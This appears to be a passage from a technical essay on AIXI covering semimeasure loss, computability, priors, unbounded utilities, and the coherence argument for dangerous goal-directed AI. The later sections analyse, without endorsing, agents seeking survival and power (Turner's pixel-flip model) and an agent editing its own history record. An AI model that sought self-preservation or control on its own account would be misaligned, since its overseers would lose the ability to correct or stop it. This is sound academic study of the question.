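Some programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will keep printing, so the mixture can't exclude all of these programs. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. A distribution with this defect is called a semimeasure, and the missing probability is the semimeasure loss. With rewards, the usual convention is that no percept means no reward. But if the utility function u assigns values to complete histories, the designer has to decide how to value a history that stops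 after, say, ten steps.

One answer is to treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure of this kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability of stopping after a given history equals the probability missing there. The designer then assigns a utility to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

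*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out what this reading implies for agents with rewards. Stopping has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally wouldn't change what an agent does, but here it makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

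They also show that AIXI grows ever more confident of surviving, whatever the true risk. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at each step, and another makes the same predictions but without the danger. After 20 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has only 12% of its original weight relative to the safe one, because the agent only sees histories in which it survived. This applies only to risks the agent has taken. An agent that has never jumped off a cliff can still believe that the jump would kill it.

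Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss corresponds to a chance of death. A program that gets stuck has merely failed to make a prediction. On their alternative interpretation, the loss represents ignorance, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history. The hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability.

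An agent still needs a single number to compare policies, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the Choquet integral. For a utility that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least b. For example, suppose a hypothesis gives a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 4, these are the only possible outcomes, and 20% is missing. A utility of at least 4 is certain, and a utility above 4 has a definite probability of 30%, so the integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. This equals the average utility when all the missing probability goes to the worst possible outcome.

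### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much the reading matters. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. After action 2, the environment has a 50% chance of producing neither that reward nor any later percept. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ.

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, the chance that it receives the reward at step t is also 2⁻ᵗ. On the death reading, this policy is therefore worth

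2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent does better to play safe.

On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a missing percept is a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. The environment stops at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and a reward of 1 from then on is worth 2¹⁻ᵗ. These continuations add another 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, bringing it to 4/3. A third option is to renormalise by scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

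| Policy | Death | Ignorance, worst case | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would be 0 forever, and the first two columns would match. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for any finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0, so the standard value function is a special case of the Choquet integral.

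The worst-case rule also removes the odd effect that Martin and colleagues found. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of the worst continuation along with all the others, so the agent's choices stay the same. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that a well-motivated form of renormalisation might be better.

Whether an optimal policy exists depends on continuity, as it did in the delay task. Wyeth and Hutter show that utility-based AIXI has an optimal policy if its utility is continuous on finite and infinite histories together. This requires a history that ends very late to be worth almost as much as an infinite history that begins the same way. A utility of 1 for surviving forever and 0 for dying at any time fails this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

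### What can be computed

AIXI is not computable, but some idealised agents are further from being computable than others. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right value, even though there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. If the guesses never fall, the quantity is computable from below.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine runs the programs. Suppose one were:

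1. A computable environment could then simulate AIXI. It could pay 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the first deviation.
2. In this environment, AIXI earns 0 at every step and learns to expect this, so the value it expects from its own policy tends to zero.
3. The environment is itself one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some positive weight w, and nothing ever contradicts it. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w.
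4. Eventually, deviating is worth more than AIXI's own choice, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI chooses the best action.

By default, AIXI isn't even limit computable, for two reasons. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value, and no finite amount of computation can establish that they do. Accepting any policy within some ε of the best solves this.

The second reason is that the original definition for an infinite horizon counts only rewards on histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent picks the second. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives, and prove that a policy within ε of the best is then limit computable.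 For a known environment that is certain to continue forever, such a policy is computable outright if the discount is computable too, so the main obstacle to computability is the mixture over all programs.

Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the analysis to knowledge-seeking agents. Two versions of these agents also have limit-computable, near-optimal policies when the horizon is finite.

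Wyeth and Hutter find that the value function remains computable from below when the utility is continuous, never negative and itself computable from below, and each finite history has a utility equal to the lowest among its continuations. As the computation runs, it assigns more probability to longer histories, and under these conditions the added probability can only raise the estimated value.

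On the death reading, the value may not be computable from below if rewards can be negative. If every reward is 0 or −1, including longer histories lowers the estimate, so the value is in general computable only from above. The result about near-optimal policies still holds because it needs only limit computability, but the difference matters for proofs that certain computable approximations converge to AIXI.

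The best-known computable approximation of AIXI is AIXItl, which limits both the length of programs and their running time. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes both limits. The time limit is unnecessary if the programs are written in a language in which every program terminates. Calculating with exact real numbers, digit by digit, lets the agent include programs of every length. Small random changes to the prior make ties between actions almost impossible, so the best action can be computed exactly with probability 1.

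These constructions are mainly of theoretical interest. Hutter reports that a more practical approximation learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text may be a practical route towards AIXI's predictor, but they don't consider the argument conclusive.

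### The choice of prior

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The usual reply is that the lengths differ by at most a constant, since one machine can simulate another with an interpreter of fixed length. A 500-bit interpreter still allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

For pure prediction, this matters less over time, because wrong programs lose weight as their predictions fail. For an agent that acts, the effect can be permanent. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the prior assigns a 60% probability that pulling an untried lever leads to rewards of 0 forever and a 40% probability that it leads to rewards of 1 forever. The expected reward from pulling the lever is 0.4 per step, so the agent never pulls it and never learns which is true. If the two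 probabilities were reversed, it would pull the lever at once.

Genewein and colleagues therefore describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though another may do better in any particular environment. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data from relevant sources as possible. More data helps with ordinary ignorance, but it doesn't help with the lever unless it includes someone who pulled it.

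### An agent outside its environment

AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI as a model of an agent that is outside its environment, and contrasts it with an agent made of the same material as its environment.

A real agent has to store its history somewhere. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that this memory is part of the environment, so the environment can change it. A utility function over histories may therefore be evaluated on a false record, and an agent that can edit the record has something like a second delusion box.

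*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. Its agents' hypotheses are "universes", which generate both the percepts and the agent's own actions, so an agent learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else. For this to work, the true universe has to be among the agent's hypotheses, even when it contains other agents of the same kind that are making predictions about that agent. The paper achieves this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle too.

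The change can alter what an agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world always defects. One of the new agents, playing against a copy of itself, takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If it assigns probability p to the copy matching its choice, it expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7.

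The framework lets an agent reason about itself and others like it, but it relies on an oracle that no physical computer has. Its agents still maximise a reward that arrives with their percepts, so they would need a separate solution to the delusion box.

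## Why unbounded utilities break expected value

AIXI ranks policies by expected utility, averaged over every computable environment. If the utility is unbounded, this average can be infinite or undefined for every policy, in which case AIXI has no basis for choosing one action over another.

### How a count of good events becomes unbounded

A utility is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. Rewards between 0 and 1 with a discount of 0.99 give a bounded utility, because no return can exceed 100. If the coffee robot instead earns 1 point for every wanted cup, with no discount and no fixed closing time, its utility is unbounded. Every history that ends has a finite total, but for any number B, a long enough history can score more than B.

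If there are finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility must be bounded. After some step n, the rest of the history can change the utility by at most 1, and there are only finitely many histories of n steps. The continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter impose on utility-based AIXI therefore already excludes an undiscounted count.

### The St Petersburg gamble

A casino tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, and pays 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The expected payment is

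½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore pay any price to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25. At that price, the player loses money 15 times out of 16.

Daniel Bernoulli, who published the puzzle in 1738, replied that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the utility of 2ⁿ dollars is n, the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a certain $4. But if the casino pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars instead, the expected utility is infinite again. For any utility function with no upper limit, some series of prizes gives an infinite expected utility.

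The same sum can arise without a casino. Suppose the coffee robot serves one wanted cup per step until its owner retires it, but doesn't know the chance of retirement. It gives probability 1/2 to a chance of 1/2 per step, probability 1/4 to a chance of 1/4, and so on. Under these hypotheses it expects to serve 2 cups, 4 cups, 8 cups and so on. Each number is finite, but their probability-weighted average is again 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

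### De Blanc's theorems

AIXI's prior contains gambles like this because a short program can specify a large number. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a short version of the argument. Writing a number m into a program takes about log₂ m extra bits, so the program's weight falls roughly like 1/m. If the program delivers m cups, its weight times its utility stays about the same however large m is, and the sum of these products over infinitely many such programs is infinite. Some numbers have much shorter descriptions. If the instruction "raise 10 to the power 100" takes 50 bits, adding it divides the program's weight by about 10¹⁵ and multiplies the number of cups by 10¹⁰⁰.

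De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general theorem. The agent picks a whole number k, the environment returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs. There are three assumptions:

- Every computable function that fits the results so far has a positive probability.
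- Some program can calculate a positive lower limit on each such function's probability from the function's code. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit satisfies this.
- The absolute value of the utility is never less than some computable function that is itself unbounded. Every unbounded computable utility satisfies this.

It follows that the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof has four steps:

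1. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs when given k. Some programs never stop, so no program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program n, construct a hypothesis that reproduces the known results. For any new input, it runs program n on k and then returns something whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as that program's output.
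3. By the second assumption, the probability of this hypothesis can't shrink faster than some computable function of n allows.
4. B exceeds the inverse of that function infinitely often. So for infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

Making the utility grow more slowly doesn't help. The logarithm of the logarithm of the number of cups is still computable and unbounded, so the theorem still applies.

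*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. The proof uses hypotheses that ignore the agent's actions and produce a fixed sequence of percepts with a very high utility, so they add the same enormous terms to every policy's expected utility. If the utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, as when a robot counts only thanks, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below, as when the robot subtracts complaints, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses still fit after any finite history.

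De Blanc considers it philosophically questionable to assume that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if a person cared about perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. Without this assumption, the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the expected utility exists depends on the particular utility function. But tying the goal to the real world probably doesn't remove the difficulty, because a short program can describe a world that contains 10¹⁰⁰ cups as easily as one that only reports them.

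Expected utility can be finite even when utility is unbounded, if the hypotheses leave out most of the computable functions that fit the data. Suppose hypothesis i predicts a utility of at most 2ⁱ and has probability 3/4ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, and the expected utility is at most 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3. This isn't a valid counterexample because it omits, for example, functions that match hypothesis 4 on every input tried so far and return something much larger on the next one. The first assumption requires these functions to have positive probability too.

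A second attempt keeps all the hypotheses but divides each one's probability by the utility it predicts. This makes the sum finite for the input in question but violates the second assumption, because a computable lower limit on these probabilities would give a computable upper limit on the utilities, and the proof shows that none exists.

### The problem without expected values

An agent might avoid these sums by ranking gambles in some other way. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities*, shows that this isn't enough. The argument uses only a relation "worse than" between lotteries, written A < B, and three premises:

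- Antisymmetry. A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities. There is a baseline X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. That is, each is worse than an even chance of the next one, with X₀ otherwise. X₀ itself is worse than an even chance of X₁.
- Dominance. If every part of one mixture is worse than the corresponding part of another, and the probabilities are the same, then the first mixture is worse.

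With no cups as the baseline, 1, 3, 9, 27, … cups would be such a series for a robot that simply counts cups. Now take the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

We can replace X₀ in the first term of L with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ in the second with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L. But adding up the probabilities gives ½ for X₀, ¼ for X₁, ⅛ for X₂ and so on, so the new lottery is L. L is therefore worse than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

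A defender of unbounded utilities can treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable and so give up dominance. Christiano objects that an agent that does this wouldn't care about doubling the probability of every good outcome.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, even a weaker principle fails. This principle says that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than X₀ is better than X₀, and likewise for worse. Suppose X₀ is worth 0 and a lottery gives utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The terms of its expected value are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, …. Grouping them in pairs from the start makes every pair negative, so the principle implies that the lottery is worse than X₀. Setting the first term aside and pairing the rest makes every part positive, so the principle also implies that the lottery is better than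 X₀.

Both proofs need lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum comment, therefore proposes revising Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice to allow unbounded utilities but only the better-behaved infinite gambles. Christiano doubts that an agent can coherently consider only finite lotteries. If a child may later face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' choices already have infinitely many possible outcomes. AIXI can't be restricted to finite lotteries because its prior is an infinite mixture.

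### A ticket that makes its owner pay for nothing

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences can lead to a foreseeable loss. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to an identical gamble on another coin, and to add $100. The trip to the stranger's house costs only $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep, Lin learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Lin's own unplayed ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, including $116, so Lin keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. Lin would have refused the swap whatever finite sum the stranger's ticket had paid, and so could have predicted the loss.

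Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has a finite or countably infinite list of possible answers, each with positive probability. Under the principle, option B is better than option A overall if it is at least as good given every answer and better given some answer. Lin prefers the unplayed ticket given any result of the stranger's ticket, and prefers the stranger's ticket given any result of Lin's own. The principle would therefore require Lin to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

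Expected utility theory already includes this principle for finite lists. People defend the finite version by pointing out that anyone who violates it may choose a plan that is worse in every case, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that these defences work equally well for infinite lists. One could object that a person at different times is like several players in a game, each of whom can be rational while the group does badly, but this objection undermines the finite principle just as much.

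Larger number systems don't solve this problem. The gamble is worth more than every finite amount, but because it always yields a finite amount, it is worth less than any outcome that is worth more than every finite amount. So no outcome could have exactly its value. Russell and Isaacs find that some infinitely large differences are acceptable. For example, a person may rank any increase in the chance of visiting an aquarium above any increase in the chance of visiting a park. But their principle excludes an endless series in which each prospect is at least twice as good as the last.

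They aren't sure that the principle is right. Methuselah might say that he would give up a sure dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, as long as it offered enough extra years. They find nothing obviously wrong with this preference, but it requires an unbounded utility function.

### Timid or reckless

The alternative to an unbounded utility also has strange consequences, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

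Any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- It is timid. In some cases, no increase in a finite payoff, however large, can compensate for a slight drop in its probability.
- It is reckless. For any certain payoff and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite payoff that is better to have with that probability.
- It is not transitive, like the taxi company's circular ranking of routes.

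Under expected utility, an agent is timid if its utility function has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. But the argument doesn't assume expected utility, so changing the decision rule doesn't avoid the choice between timidity and recklessness.

Recklessness leads back to the St Petersburg paradox. For any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than each of its outcomes. A reckless agent therefore has to reject either the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case, or the principle that an option is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes.

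### Repairs and their costs

The repairs below change the goal, the agent's beliefs or the decision rule. The last column shows how many guaranteed cups of coffee the robot would value as much as a St Petersburg gamble that pays in cups.

| Repair | What changes | Equivalent number of certain cups |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, n/(n + 1000) for n cups | Goal | About 9.6 |
| Discount of 0.99, one cup per step | Goal | About 7 |
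| Narrower prior | Beliefs | The prior excludes the gamble |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | Decision rule | About 20 |
| Comparing policies without numbers | Decision rule | None |

De Blanc calls bounding the utility function perhaps the simplest approach, because every expected utility then exists. The formula in the table still ranks guaranteed histories by their number of cups, but it ranks gambles differently, so it defines a different goal. The drawback is that the agent becomes nearly indifferent to more cups as utility approaches its limit. Going from a million cups to a billion adds slightly less utility than the first cup does.

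This also makes the agent care about unlikely possibilities in which it has achieved little. Suppose the robot has a record of serving a million cups. If it thinks there is more than about a one in a million chance that the true number is zero, it prefers a cup that counts only if the record is false to one that counts only if the record is true. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which citizens of a utopia neglect a benefit for everyone alive because of an improbable theory that their history was terrible. They also object that a limit on total value makes the importance of helping people here depend on how well things went in distant galaxies.

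Summable discounting bounds the total only if each step's reward is bounded. A robot that can win a St Petersburg gamble in a single step still has an infinite expected return. Discounting also neglects the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, one point now outweighs the combined value of a point at every step from 459 steps away onwards. Russell and Isaacs cite Vann McGee's objection that, on any bounded scale, a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date must be worth less than a chocolate bar today.

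De Blanc mentions another way to change the goal, which is to use an unbounded utility that no program can compute. If the utility of a percept sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, every policy has a finite expected utility. But this utility rewards complexity, which is rarely what a designer wants.

An agent can keep an unbounded count if its prior makes very large totals sufficiently unlikely. A robot that is certain of at least a 1% chance of retirement at each step expects at most 100 cups. But no evidence can then persuade it that its owner has made it more durable. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by the utility at stake is less rigid, but it makes the agent's beliefs about the world depend partly on how much it cares about the outcome. In the comments on the post, Christiano adds that if one person's decision could affect an enormous number of people,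 an equally large number of people could be making correlated ordinary decisions. The stakes of ordinary decisions would then be just as large, and a penalty on unusually influential positions wouldn't remove them.

**Ignoring small probabilities.** The simplest rule drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. This fails for goals over histories because long histories are all improbable. After twenty fair coin tosses, every complete history has a probability below one in a million, so a robot with that threshold would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better rule, used in the table, which sets aside the best and worst tails of the distribution except to break ties. It still gives absurd results near the threshold. For example, it treats creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than creating one with a probability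 just above it.

An agent can sometimes compare two policies with infinite expected values by averaging the difference between their payoffs. For example, a gamble that always pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg gamble on the same coin flips is clearly better, and the average difference is exactly one dollar. This method leaves the agent's goal unchanged, but it ranks few policies. If two St Petersburg gambles use separate coins, the average difference between their payoffs is undefined.

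De Blanc's construction causes the same problem for AIXI. When we compare two policies, environments that ignore the agent's actions cancel out because they give the same utility under both. But if the policies choose different actions in some situation that could arise, the prior also contains environments that give enormous utility for one action and none for the other, and environments that do the reverse. The positive differences in utility sum to infinity and the negative differences to negative infinity, so the expected difference is undefined and can't be used to rank the policies.

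## Whether history-based goals explain any behaviour, and what they imply for power-seeking

If a goal can give any value to any history, every possible behaviour fits some goal, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. This matters in AI safety because one argument for expecting dangerous AI starts from the claim that sufficiently capable AI will maximise expected utility.

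### The coherence argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, set out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for the website Arbital. He asks why an AI would care which formalism academics prefer, and answers that departing from expected utility leaves it worse off. *Expected utility formalism* gives the example of someone with circular preferences about pizza, who loses a cent on swaps that lead back to the original slice, much as the taxi company would with its routes. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the slice, does strictly better.

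The argument from there to danger has five steps. The first three follow the summary in *There are no coherence theorems*, and the last two follow Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

1. An agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
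3. So some utility function will represent it as maximising expected utility.
4. Such an agent is goal-directed, which means that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.
5. Highly capable goal-directed agents are dangerous, because they will probably be better at achieving their goals than people are at achieving theirs, and the two may conflict.

*There are no coherence theorems* rejects step 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. An agent that can't rank some pairs of options violates completeness, yet it can avoid foreseeable losses by following a rule that depends on its history, which is to refuse anything worse than an option it turned down earlier.

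### A utility function for every behaviour

Even if steps 1 to 3 are right, step 4 doesn't follow, as Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy at all, and define a utility for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under the utility function U, an agent earns 1 at every step if it follows the policy and less if it deviates. If the policy makes a robot do nothing but twitch on the floor, U gives the robot a point for each twitch the policy prescribes. Random events make no difference, since the robot earns the point for following the policy whatever it observes.

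The construction needs a small change if actions can affect how long the history lasts. Suppose the third twitch breaks the robot and ends the history, for a total of 3 points. A robot that stays still at step 3 and then resumes the prescribed behaviour has 4 points by step 5, so the third twitch is no longer optimal. Giving no points after the first deviation solves this, because the robot that stays still then gets only 2.

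Shah's argument is then:

1. Every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function over histories of actions and observations.
2. Learning only that an agent maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.
3. Some behaviour, such as twitching on the floor, is neither goal-directed nor a serious danger.
4. So maximising expected utility implies neither goal-directedness nor danger.

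The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have content, but most of them concern lotteries. Shah points out that in a deterministic world they require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. An observer who sees only which history the agent chose can always rank that history first.

The pizza example becomes unconvincing in the same way, because someone who values whole histories may enjoy swapping slices. Grace compares this to a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. The same method made the circular ranking of taxi routes transitive.

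Shah is arguing only against the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness. People might still build goal-directed AI for other reasons, such as its usefulness.

### What the replies add

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence is still informative because it could make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. Whether an agent is coherent depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

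Her example is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant values exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants a good membership and a low price, it is wasting the user's money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may do better.

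Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades. It then pursues its goals more effectively because it wastes less effort working against itself. This seems plausible for an agent that already wants ordinary things like money or points, but the argument depends largely on that starting condition, which coherence doesn't guarantee. Grace also notes that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure towards coherence may be weak.

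Another reply is based on simplicity. "It plays to win", together with the rules of chess, predicts a good chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen. Shah's utility function predicts nothing until someone supplies the complete policy. One could therefore count an agent as goal-directed only if a utility function describes its behaviour more briefly than the policy does. The comparison is needed because an agent that twitches at every step also has a short utility function, but its policy is about as short.

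On this definition, the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed is no longer empty. But it is a hypothesis about which descriptions will be efficient, and the coherence theorems don't prove it. Being convenient to describe in terms of goals also doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous, since many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things.

Defenders of the coherence argument also point to training. If developers reward an AI for results, a policy that goes in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. The AI could in principle prefer circular trades, but nothing in the training would produce that preference. This is probably the best reason to expect future AI to care about outcomes. It is a claim about how developers train AI and is consistent with Shah's argument.

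Attributing a goal to an agent can also rule out some behaviour if the observer restricts what counts as an outcome and learns what the agent would do in other situations. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a deterministic MDP in which only the state at a fixed final time has value. Suppose a robot can end the day in the kitchen or the office, and can reach either room from the hall or the stairs. If it would go to the kitchen from the hall but to the office from the stairs, no strict ranking of the two rooms explains both choices. The observer sees only one of these choices in a single day, so they must know what the robot would have done from the other starting point. They must also rule out indifference, because every policy is optimal if the robot values all final states equally.

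Knowing what an agent would do in counterfactual situations helps only because both starting points can lead to the same outcome. Shah's function already uses the complete policy, including what the agent would do after histories that never happen. If "kitchen via the hall" and "kitchen via the stairs" are different outcomes, the robot's choices are consistent again. Restricting outcomes to states also has a drawback, because an observer who ignores the history may wrongly conclude that the coffee robot's choices are inconsistent.

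### The same question with four pixels

Whether a goal is about states, observations or actions also affects how often it gives an agent a reason to stay in control. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as survival or power. To test how this thesis depends on how goals are defined, Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, used an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step.

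In one example, an agent has four steps to flip pixels in a 2 × 2 image that starts all white. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. If it flips any other pixel first, all its later flips work normally, including flips of pixel 1. The example compares flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

After the fatal flip, the agent is dead and the image is frozen, so only one final state is possible. After the harmless flip, the agent has three flips left. A four-pixel image has 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, but four flips in total always leave an even number of black pixels, which only eight patterns have (one with no black pixels, six with two and one with four). The three remaining flips are enough to reach any of these eight. Turner counted all 16, which would require an option to flip nothing.

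The fatal flip leads to only one observation history, or sequence of images, because nothing changes afterwards. After the harmless flip, the agent has four choices at each of three steps, and each choice produces a different next image, so there are 4³ = 64 possible observation histories.

With **action-observation histories**, the harmless flip still leads to 64 histories, but the fatal flip now does too, since the dead agent can still choose among four actions at each step. The histories after the fatal flip all contain the same images but differ in their recorded actions.

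If a goal gives every outcome a different value, each outcome is best in an equal share of all the possible rearrangements of those values. When one outcome follows the fatal flip and n follow the harmless one, the harmless flip is therefore better in n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements.

| The goal assigns values to | Outcomes after the fatal flip | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Rearranged goals that favour pixel 2 |
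|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 8/9, about 89% |
| Observation histories | 1 | 64 | 64/65, about 98.5% |
| Action-observation histories | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

Turner describes these results as moderate, strong and no instrumental convergence. The difference between the first two grows with the episode's length. With 50 steps, there are still eight final states after the harmless flip, but 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Almost every rearranged goal over observation histories then favours survival.

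The same reasoning applies to actions that limit the agent without killing it. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels. It then has 2³ = 8 possible observation histories, compared with 64 after flipping pixel 2. Flipping pixel 2 is better in 64/72 of the rearrangements, again about 89%.

The last row of the table follows from a symmetry. Each history that begins with the fatal flip can be paired with the one that begins with pixel 2 and continues with the same three actions. Swapping the values within every pair turns a goal that favours the fatal flip into one that favours pixel 2. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so there are equal numbers of each type. Observation histories can't be paired this way because there are 64 on one side and only one on the other.

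Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a random goal over action-observation histories will tend to look like random twitching. This is close to Shah's point. If a goal can reward any sequence of actions for its own sake, their consequences no longer give a reason to choose one action over another.

The symmetry depends on the dead agent continuing to act. If death ended the record of actions too, the fatal flip would again lead to one history, and 64 out of 65 rearranged goals would favour survival. So Turner's result applies better to an agent that has lost its influence than to one that has stopped running. A designer can also make observation histories as detailed as action-observation histories by showing the agent its last action at every step. The dead agent in the example would then have 64 observation histories as well.

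### What the counts assume

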